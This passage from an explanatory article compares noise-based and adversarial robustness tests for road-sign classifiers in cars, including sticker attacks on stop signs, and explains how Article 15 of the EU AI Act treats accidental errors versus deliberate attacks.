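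A classifier that only just meets this limit may still be very easy to attack. If the boundary is flat, an error rate of one in 100,000 puts the boundary about 0.21 from the image, a change of roughly one grey level per pixel value. This small distance doesn't matter for a decision about the camera, because the camera's noise will almost never move the image far enough toward the boundary to cross it.

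The car's failure rate also differs from the error rate for one image. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, and that researchers have no established way to translate a network's failure rate into the system's. Safety standards such as IEC 61508 set acceptable failure rates for systems according to how critical they are. A car might take 30 images of a sign as it approaches and act on the most common reading. If the noise is independent from one image to the next, the majority would almost never be wrong, even with an error rate of 1% per image. Fog or dirt on the lens affects all 30 images alike, so the manufacturer has to test for those separately, with realistic examples.

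Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that cars will misread it. The stickers are also in every image, so a majority vote gives little protection. Stickers that cover 5% of the image and change the pixel values there by 0.5 have an L2 length of about 6.2, more than twelve times the usual budget. Neither the noise test nor a high robust accuracy at 8/255 gives useful information about this threat.

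The manufacturer needs to search over the sticker designs that a person could plausibly use. But the person cannot control the car's distance, its angle or the light, so the test should try each design under many random combinations of these conditions. The result is the average error rate for the most damaging design that the search finds. The test therefore combines a worst case over designs with an average over viewing conditions.

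| Threat | Suitable test | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise with a known distribution | Error rate under that noise | Whether the camera is good enough at night, and how many images to combine |
| Camera noise with an uncertain distribution | Highest error rate over the plausible distributions | How much safety margin to leave |
| Stickers or paint on the sign | Search over designs, averaged over random views | Whether the car may rely on the classifier alone or also needs a map of stop signs |
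| Someone altering the image data inside the car | Robust accuracy within a small budget, as a minimum test | How strongly to protect the data between the camera and the classifier |

The standard worst-case tests fit the last case best, although a person with that much access could often replace the whole image, which is part of the dispute over small-norm attacks. The number of attempts also matters. A fleet that reads five million signs a day and misreads one in 100,000 would make about 50 errors a day, and the manufacturer can plan for those. It can't make the same calculation for stickers, because the number of misreadings depends on how many people decide to use stickers.

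### Where the law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act separates the two threats in a similar way. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system or its environment, and suggests backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised people to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. These include adversarial examples, or "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and poisoned training data.

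*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes (non-adversarial robustness) and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones (adversarial robustness). The classification therefore depends on why an input is unusual. If a shopkeeper's poster happens to cover part of a stop sign and a classifier misreads the sign, that is an error in the environment, but if someone designed the same poster to fool the classifier, it is an adversarial example. The paper also notes a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which defines cybersecurity differently.

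*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains that the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. This definition fits well with a tolerated failure rate when errors are accidental. But the probability of harm from an attack depends on people's motives and skill, which neither a noise test nor a worst-case test can measure.

Article 15 requires resilience to errors to be as high as possible, and protection against attacks to suit the circumstances and the risks, but it does not specify a noise distribution, a tolerated failure rate or a perturbation budget. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* concludes that the definition of robustness and the rules based on it are still not specific enough, and that nobody knows how much detail the technical standards will add.

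Those standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, cites the delay as one reason that compliance has been harder than expected. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, so Article 15 will affect a road-sign classifier in a car only indirectly.
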